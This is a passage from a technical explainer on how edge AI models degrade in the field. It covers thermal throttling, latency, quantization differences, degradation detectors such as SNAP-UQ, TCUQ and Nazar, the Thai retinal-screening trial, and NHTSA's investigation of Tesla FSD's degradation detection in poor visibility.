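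Using a smaller model instead of a more heavily quantized one has its own risks. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) compared a 4-bit model with about 7.6 billion parameters, which answered 73% of questions correctly on clean pictures, and a 16-bit model with 0.5 billion, which answered 70% correctly. The scoring for half of the questions was lenient. Erol then took pictures that both models had described correctly and asked whether an object in the picture was absent. On one of the two datasets, the small model wrongly answered yes every time, compared with 14% of the time for the large one. On the other dataset, the large model had about 99.9% confidence in its answers, but only 56% of them were right.

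With blur, each model gave 3 fewer correct answers out of 100, too few to show a difference between them. The models differ in design as well as size and precision, and they ran on a desktop graphics card, so the study does not show that compression alone caused the errors.

### Heat and battery limits

Nearly all the electrical power that a chip uses turns into heat. If the chip runs at constant power, its temperature approaches

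T = T_air + R·P

where T_air is the temperature of the surrounding air, P is the power in watts, and R is the number of degrees by which each watt warms the chip. A sealed case raises R. When the chip reaches its temperature limit, the device lowers the clock speed, which engineers call throttling.

Three studies measured how much this can slow a model. *Sustainable Edge Vision via Empirically Calibrated DVFS* (Marasini and Zhou, 2026) ran an object detector on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, with its fan disconnected. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026) had two phones write the same essay repeatedly with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. *Seeing at the Edge* (2026) ran a vision-language model on a Raspberry Pi.

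| Device | Study | Load | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5 without a fan | Marasini and Zhou | 30 minutes of object detection | 15% compared with a fan |
| Raspberry Pi, main processor | *Seeing at the Edge* | Throttling began after 14–17 minutes | About 24% |
| iPhone 16 Pro | Tummalapalli and colleagues | Three essays in a row | About 40% |
| Galaxy S24 Ultra | Tummalapalli and colleagues | 20 essays in a row | About 15% |

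All the tests in the table with a reported temperature took place in rooms at 20 to 25 °C. The fanless Raspberry Pi throttled 1,823 times in half an hour. Limiting its clock speed in advance prevented this with almost no loss in frames per second, but exploratory tests suggested that such control would fail in air of about 27 °C or more. A ten-minute test of the vision-language model would not have shown any throttling. A separate accelerator chip running the same model stayed about 30 °C cooler and did not slow down.

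A battery also limits total energy and sometimes power. A phone battery that holds 15 watt-hours lasts three hours at 5 watts. The laptop graphics processor in Tummalapalli and colleagues' study was limited to about 34 watts on battery power, less than half its rated 75. Throttling does not necessarily save energy, because each answer takes longer. *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026) suggests switching to a smaller model when a phone gets hot. This would keep the phone responsive, but its accuracy would then depend on the surrounding temperature.

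Hot weather can slow a chip so much that a robot goes many seconds without an on-time detection. In *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat*, Roy, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot with a 25-watt chip in a sealed case. The chip's temperature rises 2 °C above the surrounding air for each watt, and its limit is 90 °C. In air at 35 °C the chip settles at 85 °C, but at 45 °C it would reach 95 °C, so it starts to throttle after about a minute. When the robot always used its largest detector at 45 °C, the chip was throttled 20% of the time, and the robot once went 12.5 seconds without an on-time detection. At 55 °C the chip was throttled 76% of the time, and the longest gap between on-time detections was 91 seconds.

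Roy and colleagues chose a harsh case and a strict deadline. The large detector missed that deadline about half the time even on a cool chip. With 25% more time per frame, throttling did little harm. A program that forecast the chip's temperature and switched to smaller detectors avoided throttling, but at 55 °C its detections agreed less closely with those of the largest detector.

### How a late prediction becomes a wrong one

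Marasini and Zhou found that their detector gave exactly the same outputs at every clock speed. A slower chip does not make the detector misread a frame, but by the time the answer arrives the scene has changed. An object that moves at speed v relative to the device travels

distance = v × delay

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), a delay of 100 milliseconds is 2 metres of travel.

Even slow movement can make a correct detection count as an error. Suppose a detector draws a perfect box around a pedestrian who is half a metre wide and crosses the road at 1.5 metres per second. After 200 milliseconds the pedestrian has moved 0.3 metres. The old box and the true one now share 0.2 metres of a combined width of 0.8 metres, an overlap of 25%. At the usual threshold of 50%, the result counts as both a missed pedestrian and a false detection.

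*Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) introduced a test that compares a detector's latest finished prediction with where the objects are at that moment. On street videos, one detector's average precision fell from 38.0 in ordinary scoring to 6.2 in this test. Forecasting how objects would move, together with better scheduling, raised the score to 17.8. Simulating unlimited processors raised it only to 20.3, because each frame still took time to process. A faster but less accurate detector can therefore be a better choice for a moving device than the most accurate one, because it can score higher in real time.

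Newer systems lose less accuracy when running in real time, but the loss still depends on the chip. In *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran StreamPETR, which locates objects in three dimensions from six cameras. It processed 26.1 frames a second on a desktop graphics card and 2.1 on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for robots and vehicles. Its mean average precision in real time was 0.391 on the desktop card and 0.299 on the Orin. Their own system, which predicts how each object will move while the computer is processing, scored 0.353 on the Orin.

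The delay can be up to twice the processing time, because a result stays in use until the next one is ready. At 2.1 frames a second, each frame takes about 0.48 seconds, so a prediction can be 0.95 seconds old. A vehicle moving at 20 metres per second travels 19 metres in that time. *StreamYOLO* (2022) found that the largest possible loss from delay depends on the vehicle's speed.

For other tasks, delay hardly matters. In *On-Device Language Models for Privacy-Preserving Stress Prediction* (2026), models took between 0.4 and 3.2 seconds to estimate a person's stress from health data, and stress is unlikely to change much in that time.

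### Missing inputs and missing answers

The company that made a device often cannot tell that its predictions are wrong. One reason to run a model on the device is to keep recordings private, but that privacy also prevents engineers from using the recordings to find errors. Bandwidth also limits how much video they can collect, since 1,000 cameras streaming at 4 megabits a second each produce 43 terabytes a day.

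Even with all the video, the engineers would not know the correct output for each frame. Someone would have to label the frames by hand, and measuring a rare error takes many labels. If people check n randomly chosen frames and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. To show that it is below one in a million, they would have to check 3 million frames without finding an error. At five seconds a frame, that would take more than 4,000 hours, and the result would apply only to the conditions in which the frames were recorded.

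A device that processes 30 frames a second and gets one frame in a million wrong makes an error every 9.3 hours on average. A fleet of 100,000 such cameras running continuously would produce three wrong frames every second. On an unattended device, an error that affects every frame can continue until an owner complains or an accident happens.

Correct answers can also arrive late or never. In their position paper *From Edge AI to Adaptive Edge AI*, Pittorino and Roveri (2026) point out that a device's own actions can determine what feedback it gets. For example, if a vibration sensor warns that a bearing is about to fail and a technician replaces it, nobody learns whether it would have failed. If the sensor gives no warning and the bearing breaks, the error is obvious. The record then contains more evidence about missed faults than about false alarms.

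Pittorino and Roveri also note that different faults can cause the same drop in performance. A camera may start to miss pedestrians because its lens is dirty, the scene is unfamiliar or its chip has overheated, and each problem needs a different remedy.

### Varied devices and slow updates

A data centre can run one version of a model on identical machines, but a phone app may have four versions in use across 20 phone models and three versions of the operating system, which makes 240 combinations. A single network run on just five phones gave unstable answers for 14–17% of images.

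Quantization adds another difference, because each type of phone needs its own conversion. Hu and colleagues used TensorFlow Lite and CoreML to convert the same DenseNet-121, which identifies wild animals in photographs, to 8 bits. Its accuracy fell by 19 percentage points with TensorFlow Lite and by 8 points with CoreML, although a ResNet-50 for the same task lost almost nothing with either. Android and iPhone users could therefore see very different error rates from the "same" model. *When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) adds that repeating a conversion with the same tool may produce a model that behaves differently.

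Devices can also stay in use for years while their sensors age and their surroundings change. Waymo could update its whole fleet quickly because it owns the cars, but a camera manufacturer often depends on its customers to install updates. If customers update half of the remaining outdated devices each month, a fleet of one million still has about 15,600 outdated devices after six months. Devices that are offline or no longer supported may never get the update.

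Retraining a model on the phone is usually impractical. Hu and colleagues explain that developers deliver the model as a finished package that is hard to change, and adapting it during use needs memory that small devices often lack. When Hu and colleagues retrained the original models on the inputs that caused disagreements, quantization produced new disagreements on other inputs.

Smaller updates are easier to distribute. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues left their quantized DeiT-Small unchanged and added a correction of about 0.3 megabytes to its last layer. The correction recovered 2.7 of the 5.6 points lost at low contrast, but only 0.4 of the 4.3 points lost under Gaussian noise. It is trained for one quantized model, so a varied fleet would need several versions.

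### Local inference or a server

Running a model on the device also removes some risks. Inference continues when the connection fails. If a connection works 99% of the time, a camera that depends on a server gets no answers for more than 14 minutes a day. Belgoumri and colleagues add that a distributed system has no single point of failure, whereas one server outage can stop every device that depends on it. Distribution protects against broken machines, but not against a flaw in a model that all the devices share.

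A device can also use information that a server may not receive, such as the uncompressed picture, the exposure settings, the chip's temperature and readings from its other sensors. A wearable can compare today's heart rate with its owner's usual range. Sending all of this to a server would take more bandwidth and expose more private data.

A server, on the other hand, can run a much larger model. Under auto exposure in ImageNet-ES, the small EfficientNet-B0 was 51% accurate and the large DINOv2-g 84%. Whether a device should use a server's answer depends partly on how often it arrives in time. Suppose a local model is right 90% of the time and a server's model 96%, and that a fraction p of the server's answers arrive before the deadline. If the device has no answer of its own to fall back on, it is right

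0.96 × p

of the time. This is better than the local model only if p is above 93.75%. If the device also runs its local model and uses that answer whenever the server is late, it is right

0.96 × p + 0.90 × (1 − p)

of the time, which is never worse than 90%. The calculation assumes that lost connections are unrelated to how difficult the pictures are. A storm could make both worse at once.

Sending data to a larger model on a server lowers the risk when the decision can wait, the larger model is clearly better and the device has a safe local fallback. Checking a skin photograph or an unclear factory defect can meet these conditions. Sending data adds risk when the device needs an answer within a fraction of a second, as in emergency braking, or when it stops working without a reply. Heavy compression before sending can also remove detail that the larger model needs.

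Many systems save bandwidth by sending only the inputs the local model is unsure about. Pittorino and Roveri warn that this can fail under covariate shift, because a model that is overconfident in unfamiliar conditions will not send the inputs it most needs help with. Requests for help can also come from the whole fleet at once, as happened when the power cut in San Francisco overloaded Waymo's human agents. A server sized for average demand may then respond too late when the devices need it most.

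## Detecting that a deployed model has degraded

A device in the field has no correct answers to compare its predictions with, so it has to use indirect signs to infer whether its sensors or predictions have become unreliable. Some methods detect unusual inputs and others predict which answers are wrong, and the two can flag different inputs. Suppose a sign-reading camera processes 1,000 frames, 100 of them foggy, and misreads 20 of the foggy frames and 45 of the clear ones. A perfect fog detector would flag all 100 foggy frames, including 80 that the camera read correctly, and would miss 45 of the 65 errors.

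| Method | What it observes | What it detects | Extra cost on the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor checks | Raw readings | Faulty or unusual readings | A few comparisons per reading |
| Image quality | Pixels | Poor pictures | A few operations per pixel, or a second network |
| Model confidence | The model's scores | Likely wrong answers | Almost none |
| Out-of-distribution score | Inputs, or values inside the network | Unusual inputs | Tens of kilobytes in small versions |
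| Statistical test | Recent readings or scores | A change over time | Memory for recent values |

### Sensor checks

A range check flags readings outside fixed limits, and a rate check flags any reading that differs too much from the previous one:

|y(t) − y(t−1)| > r

If the rate check allows a change of at most r = 5 °C between consecutive readings, a room thermometer that jumps from 22 to 63 °C fails it, but one that drifts by 0.5 °C per reading passes. A stuck sensor also passes, unless the device separately checks that the readings vary over a longer period.

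Comparing two sensors can reveal drift, unless both drift together. If two thermometers have independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.5, or about 0.7 °C. An alarm threshold of three standard deviations, 2.1 °C, causes a false alarm on about 0.3% of readings. If one thermometer drifts by 0.5 °C a month, the average difference crosses the threshold after about four months.

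If two sensors disagree, the device can't determine which one is wrong, as with duplicated calculations, but with three it can use the middle reading. A system that responds to a suspected fault by isolating a component may switch off the one that still works. Pittorino and Roveri list this misattribution among the typical failures of such systems.

### Image quality

Simple quality checks measure a picture's average brightness, its share of saturated pixels and its sharpness. One measure of sharpness is the average squared difference between neighbouring pixels. For a sharp edge with the values 0, 0, 255, 255, the differences are 0, 255 and 0, and the score is 21,675. If blur turns the edge into 0, 85, 170, 255, every difference is 85 and the score falls to 7,225, a third of its original value.

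Noise increases the differences between neighbouring pixels, so a sharpness check based on those differences can pass a dark, noisy picture. It can also reject a photograph of a plain wall that is in focus. People's judgement of image quality is an imperfect guide to model accuracy too, because models correctly classified some ImageNet-ES photos that people could hardly make out.

Developers can train a second network to judge whether an image is good enough for a particular task. *Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images* (Nderitu, Nunez do Rio and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that estimates whether a handheld photograph of the retina contains enough detail for a diagnosis. These photographs often turn out poorly when the pupil has not been widened with eye drops. The network's estimate comes closer to predicting errors than a sharpness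 score does, but the diagnostic model can still misread a good picture.

### Model confidence

A classifier with several possible answers usually converts its scores s₁, s₂, … into probabilities with the softmax formula:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Scores of 5, 3 and 0 give probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 1%. A device that flags every prediction with less than 90% confidence would flag this prediction. The model has already computed the scores, so the check adds almost no computation.

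The errors that go undetected are typically ones the model makes with high confidence, and covariate shift can make these more common. Small models may have an advantage here, since *QUTE*, by Ghanathe and Wilton (2024), reports that overconfidence decreases as models get smaller. Its method adds several lightweight outputs to a network and uses weights from the network's earlier layers to improve their estimates of uncertainty. On low-power microcontrollers, the resulting models were on average 59% smaller and 31% faster than the alternatives.

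### Out-of-distribution scores

Out-of-distribution detection measures how far an input lies from the training data. The Mahalanobis distance does this while allowing for features that normally vary together:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is a list of features, μ is its average in the training data, and Σ describes how much the features vary and how they correlate. Suppose two features each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The point (2, 2) has a d² of about 4, while (2, −2) has a d² of 80, although both points are the same straight-line distance from the average. The second point is much more unusual because the two features normally rise and fall together.

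Angioli, Persson and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Detection on Resource-Constrained Devices with Reservoir Computing*, used this distance to detect abnormal sounds from toy cars on a microcontroller. Each moment of sound updates a list of numbers through fixed connections that need no training. The device then measures how far the final list is from those produced by normal recordings. The model occupies 24 kilobytes, and each inference takes 0.32 milliseconds and an estimated 24 microjoules, not counting the work of splitting the sound into frequencies. On 248 test recordings its AUC was 0.869, so a random abnormal recording would score higher than a random normal one about 87% of the time. The method detects unusual sounds, but can't by itself show whether another model's predictions are wrong.

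*SNAP-UQ*, by Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025), looks for unusual behaviour inside a classifier. At two points in the network, a small added component predicts the next layer's values from the previous layer's. If it predicts an average of μᵢ and a standard deviation of σᵢ for each of d values aᵢ, the surprise at that layer is

(1/d) Σ ((aᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)²

If the component predicted 10 ± 2 and the actual value is 16, that value adds 9 to the sum. Developers then use labelled examples, some of them corrupted, to convert the surprise into an estimated probability of error. A speech-command classifier with this detector needed 118 kilobytes of storage and 51 kilobytes of working memory on the smaller of two microcontrollers, and took 113 milliseconds per input. The classifier without the detector was larger and slower in the same test, but it was built differently, so the detector probably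 does not save memory.

The table shows Lamaakal and colleagues' AUC scores for predicting wrong answers and for detecting unusual inputs. The unusual inputs were clothing for the digit classifier, background sounds for the speech classifier and house numbers for the object classifier. G-ODIN is a specialised out-of-distribution detector.

| Task | Plain confidence | G-ODIN | QUTE | SNAP-UQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
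| Wrong answers, digits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Wrong answers, speech | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Wrong answers, objects | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Unusual inputs, digits | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Unusual inputs, speech | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Unusual inputs, objects | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

The score of 0.07 means the digit classifier was more confident about a picture of clothing than about a digit in 93% of pairs. G-ODIN was the best at detecting unusual pictures for the object classifier, but it was slightly worse than plain confidence at predicting the classifier's errors. A developer therefore has to decide which task matters before choosing a detector.

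### Tests for a change over time

A single reading or score may look normal when the overall pattern has changed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test therefore compares a set of recent values with a reference set. For every value v, it calculates the share of each set that lies below v. Its result, D, is the largest difference between the two shares.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can compare a model's recent confidence scores with those it produced when it was new. Its statistic, D, is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 10% of the original scores were below 90% confidence and 30 of the latest 100 are, D is at least 0.20. With a large reference set and n recent scores, chance alone produces a D above about 1.36/√n only 5% of the time. For 100 scores this limit is 0.136, so the change is probably real. For 25 scores it is 0.27, so a gap of 0.20 could be due to chance.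 A device that ran the test every hour on new data would have about one false alarm a day, even if the model had not degraded.

The test can't detect a fault that was already present when the device recorded the reference set. It also reacts to harmless changes, such as when a wildlife camera records more deer in autumn and its model is less confident about deer than about foxes. A positive result therefore shows that something has changed, but not whether the predictions have become worse.

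### Base rates and false alarms

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when degradation is rare. Suppose 1% of inputs are degraded, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of normal inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 are degraded and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 normal ones. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are real.

If p is the share of degraded inputs, h the share of them that the detector catches and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

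p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

For half the alarms to be real in this example, the developer would have to reduce the false alarm rate from 5% to just under 1%. This problem doesn't show up in tests with equal numbers of normal and degraded inputs, where about 95% of the detector's alarms would be real even with a 5% false alarm rate.

### Combining successive frames

Fog or a dirty lens usually affects many frames in a row, so a camera can wait for several flags before it raises an alarm. The table assumes that the five frames in a group are either all degraded or all normal, that 1% of groups are degraded, and that the detector's mistakes are independent from frame to frame.

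| Rule | Degraded groups caught | False alarm rate | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame only | 95% | 5% | 16% |
| At least 3 flags in 5 frames | 99.9% | 0.12% | 90% |
| At least 4 flags in 5 frames | 97.7% | 0.003% | 99.7% |

Waiting for five readings takes about a sixth of a second with a camera running at 30 frames a second, but five hours with a sensor that takes one reading an hour.

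The improvement disappears if the mistakes persist. A white wall that triggers the detector in one frame will trigger it in the next four as well. Suppose persistent causes like this produce false alarms in 4% of normal groups, and random noise accounts for the rest of the 5%. The rule of three flags in five then removes nearly all the random false alarms but none of the persistent ones, and only about 20% of alarms are real. Missed faults can persist too, because a drifting sensor that looks normal in one reading also looks normal in the next. Frames taken further apart, or readings from a different type of sensor, provide more independent evidence.

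*TCUQ*, by Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025), runs on a microcontroller and keeps a record of the last 16 pictures or 20 sound inputs. It checks how much the model's probabilities, internal features and chosen answer differ from those one, two and four inputs earlier, and combines these changes with the model's current confidence into a single score. The device can withhold its answer when the score is among the highest 10% of recent scores, as long as it withholds no more than 15% of answers overall.

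In tests of both methods, simulated corruption began partway through a stream of inputs, and the detector had to flag that accuracy over the last 100 inputs had dropped. Lamaakal and colleagues report that SNAP-UQ had an average precision of 0.66 on digits and 0.65 on speech, compared with 0.54 and 0.52 for plain confidence. Its median detection delay was 24 inputs for digits and 41 for speech, compared with 42 and 67 for plain confidence.

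TCUQ's average scores were almost the same as SNAP-UQ's, at 0.66 and 0.63. On small pictures of objects, its score was only 0.28 for the mildest corruption and 0.80 for the most severe, so it may well miss the early stages of a gradual decline. Its effect on speed is unclear, because the paper gives its speed advantage over a competing method on speech as 43% in one place and 27% in another.

The test streams were separate pictures and recordings, which vary more from one to the next than the frames of a real video. A persistent fault could be harder for TCUQ to detect. A dirty lens, for example, can produce the same wrong answer every time, which looks consistent. TCUQ's threshold also follows recent scores, so after a long period of fog only the worst 10% of foggy frames would still exceed it.

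### Nazar

A fleet of devices can provide evidence that a single device lacks. *Nazar* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) collects warnings from many phones, looks for a shared cause and sends back adapted models, without needing users to supply correct answers.

In Hao and colleagues' system, each phone flags a prediction if the model's confidence is below 90%. They ruled out detectors that need examples of degraded inputs, a second model or backpropagation. They also tried the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test on groups of confidence scores. It did slightly better than the threshold with groups of more than four pictures, but a phone that takes two pictures a day would need days to collect that many.

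The threshold is a weak detector. In a test with equal numbers of normal and degraded pictures, its best F1 score was 0.73, compared with 0.67 for a detector that flags every picture.

To compensate for this, Nazar pools the flags. After each prediction, the phone sends the operator the flag together with its device number, location, time and model version, and the operator's software looks up the local weather. By default, the phone also uploads 1% of its pictures. Hao and colleagues illustrate the search for a cause with a log from two phones:

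| Phone | City | Weather | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Helsinki | Clear | No |
| B | New York | Clear | No |
| B | New York | Clear | Yes |
| B | New York | Snow | Yes |
| A | Helsinki | Snow | Yes |

The phones flagged both pictures taken in snow and one of the three taken in clear weather. Snow therefore has a risk ratio of 3, meaning that a picture taken in snow was three times as likely to be flagged as one taken in clear weather. The risk ratio for New York is only 1.3, because the phones flagged two of the three pictures from New York and one of the two from Helsinki. Nazar accepts a possible cause if it accounts for at least 1% of the log and at least 1% of the flags, more than 51% of its pictures are flagged, and its risk ratio is above 1.1.

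Both snow and New York pass at this stage. Nazar then merges narrower explanations, such as snow in New York, into the broader one. Next it removes the flags that snow already explains and recalculates the rest. New York has only one flag left for its three pictures, so it drops out, leaving snow as the only cause.

The operator's servers then adapt a copy of the model to the uploaded pictures from snowy places. The method, TENT, adjusts only the batch normalisation layers, to make the model's predictions on those pictures more decisive. In ResNet-50 these layers take up 0.4 of the network's 92 megabytes, so the update is small enough to send to phones. Each phone keeps a few versions and uses the one that best matches its current conditions, or a version for normal conditions if none matches.

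Adapting a model to each cause of degradation separately worked much better than adapting it to all of them at once. Hao and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on clean animal pictures and on pictures with 16 kinds of simulated degradation. It was 38.7% accurate without adaptation, 42.4% with one version adapted to all of them and 61.5% with a separate version for each cause. This test assumed that the system always knew the cause. A wrong diagnosis could greatly reduce accuracy, because the version for fog was 66.7% accurate in fog but only 26.8% accurate on clean pictures.

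Nazar usually found the cause when it had to search for it. It grouped the pictures perfectly in seven of eight tests with different combinations of simulated rain, snow and fog. In a test of the complete system on street pictures, average accuracy was 10.1% to 19.4% higher than with a single model that kept adapting to all the pictures. Searching for the cause and producing the finished models took 49.5 minutes on average, of which the search took 46 seconds.

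When some animals were much more common than others and the weather effects were moderate, Nazar did no better than the single adapted model until it had more pictures for each update. The phones and the weather in the pictures were simulated, although the timing of the weather followed historical records. In a real fleet, models would also degrade for reasons that the log doesn't record. If one manufacturer's lenses were faulty, for example, Nazar might attribute the errors to a phone model or a city instead. It also requires users to share locations and some pictures, which sacrifices some of the privacy of on-device inference.

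### What a device can do after an alarm

The simplest response is to abstain, or give no answer. If a wrong answer does harm W and abstaining does harm A, the device should abstain when its probability of error is above A/W. For example, if a wrong answer is 20 times as harmful as no answer, the threshold is 5%. This only works if the device's estimate of that probability is reasonably accurate.

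Taking a new reading is often easy. A second photograph can fix motion blur or a badly timed reflection, but not a scratched lens. The number of attempts should be limited, or the device may keep retaking the picture until a bad one happens to pass.

A simpler rule can replace the model when the rule needs less information. For example, an ageing gas sensor that confuses one gas with another could stop naming the gas and keep its general alarm. A robot could slow down or stop. Pittorino and Roveri warn that a system may switch rapidly between two modes when its signals are noisy. Designers can prevent this by requiring stronger evidence to leave the fallback than to stay in it.

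Handing over to a person works only if someone is available and has enough time, which was not the case in the San Francisco power cut. In a moving car, the warning also has to come early enough for the driver to react, which is a central issue for Tesla's degradation detection.

### Rejected images in Thai eye clinics

A trial of a Google system in Thailand showed that abstaining can have serious drawbacks. The system examined photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that it was more than 90% accurate and could in principle give a result within ten minutes, whereas nurses sometimes waited ten weeks for a specialist's assessment. The model ran in the cloud, not on the clinics' own devices, so slow internet connections caused further delays. At one clinic,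 staff could screen only ten patients in the first two hours.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. They found that the clinics could not always provide the image quality the model required. Nurses often took the photographs in poor light while screening dozens of patients an hour, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean missing work. Some nurses believed the rejected images showed no disease and spent time retaking or editing them.

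The rejections may have prevented some wrong diagnoses, but they moved the work to already scarce specialists. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes and aimed to screen 60% of those people each year. If the system rejected one patient in five, it would create 540,000 extra referrals a year, or 2,700 per specialist.

During the study described in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020), the researchers stopped having the system automatically refer every patient whose image was rejected. Eye specialists instead began to review those images alongside the patients' medical records. This still took specialists' time, but it spared some patients an unnecessary journey.

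*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of the system on 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics from December 2018 to March 2020. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the images, with almost the same rate of false alarms. In total, 31.5% of patients were referred because of disease, poor vision or an unusable image, but it is unclear from this combined figure how many were referred because of image quality alone.

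## Camera-based driving in poor visibility: a US investigation and the safety standards

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) can steer, accelerate and brake by itself, but the driver must watch the road and take over when the system cannot handle a situation. FSD uses only cameras to monitor the road. Glare, fog or dust can hide a car or pedestrian from them, so the system must also detect when its cameras are impaired and warn the driver in time. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has been investigating since 2024 whether FSD does this.

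### The investigation

NHTSA requires carmakers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance. In four of the reported crashes, a Tesla had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD switched on. One of these crashes killed a pedestrian, and another injured someone. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), covering an estimated 2.4 million vehicles.

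On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. According to Electrek (2026), an electric-vehicle news site, this is the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, still with one death and one injury. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related, but does not count them among the nine.

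### The alleged defect

NHTSA has narrowed its description of the problem. Its first set of questions to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), described the alleged defect as FSD's failure to fully detect reduced visibility or respond appropriately to it, which could include a car that recognised fog but drove too fast. Since March 2026, NHTSA has instead alleged that the "degradation detection system", the software that should recognise when the cameras are impaired, fails to detect the impairment and to warn the driver appropriately. The definition leaves out conditions the car can overcome, such as ordinary rain (with its wipers) and darkness (with its headlights).

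In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

A late warning can be as useless as none. If a driver takes t seconds to react and then brakes at a deceleration of a, a car travelling at speed v needs

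stopping distance = v·t + v²/(2a)

A driver travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with a reaction time of 2 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², needs about 95 metres to stop, 50 while reacting and 45 while braking. The warning therefore has to come almost four seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle at that speed. If glare hides the obstacle until it is 60 metres away, a warning triggered by the obstacle comes too late, even if the software recognises it instantly. The system has to respond to the glare by warning the driver earlier or slowing the car down. At 65 km/h, the same driver could stop within 60 metres.

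In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver who is looking away is more likely to miss a silent alert. Tesla may have had a sensible reason, since drivers learn to ignore alarms that sound too often, but it has not explained the change publicly. NHTSA has asked for the studies behind the change.

### Tesla's update and the gaps in its crash data

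The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its report on the crash on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. NHTSA reports in its summary of the first stage, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), that by Tesla's own analysis the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time.

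"Affected" is a weaker claim than "prevented", because an alert that came a second earlier would affect a crash even if the driver still could not stop. In the other six crashes, Tesla did not identify any likely effect. In March 2026 NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and its concerns covered both the original and updated systems.

The number of crashes is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing crashes with FSD uniformly. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), it opened a separate audit because Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. But the count could also include crashes in which the driver had taken over before the impact, because a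 crash is counted as relevant if FSD was on at any point in the last 15 seconds before it.

People outside NHTSA and Tesla can check little of this. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla argued that publishing its answers would help competitors improve their technology. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that a later answer has no public version. In a separate case, the Washington Post sued for crash records, and a federal judge ruled that Tesla's crash narratives and hardware and software versions were confidential, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). Without the software versions, outside researchers cannot compare crashes before and after an update.

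### "Radar Saves Us" and direct photon counting

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One concerns an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had submitted during the first stage. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. NHTSA asked for the related emails, meeting notes, test records and safety assessments. The document is not public. Its title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but does not show how large the benefit was or whether later software made up for the loss of radar.

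Another request concerns "direct photon counting", which Tesla said in April 2025 eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its cameras. The name suggests that the network uses the sensor's raw readings instead of a picture finished by the image signal processor. Suppose a pixel can hold 30,000 electrons, and the processor turns everything above 60% of that into pure white. If glare raises the pixel showing a parked car to 19,000 electrons and the pixel showing the road behind it to 20,000, both look white in the finished picture, but the raw readings still differ by 1,000 electrons, about seven times the photon noise. If glare fills both pixels, the raw readings are identical too. The technique could therefore reduce the effect of glare considerably without eliminating it. It can do much less about thick fog or dust, which block light before it reaches the lens.

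NHTSA also asked for the evidence needed to judge the detector in two versions of Tesla's software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It requested the numbers of correct detections, missed detections and false alarms for each version, and the number of training examples that show fog, glare or dust. It asked separately whether changes that reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility had also made the system miss more real hazards.

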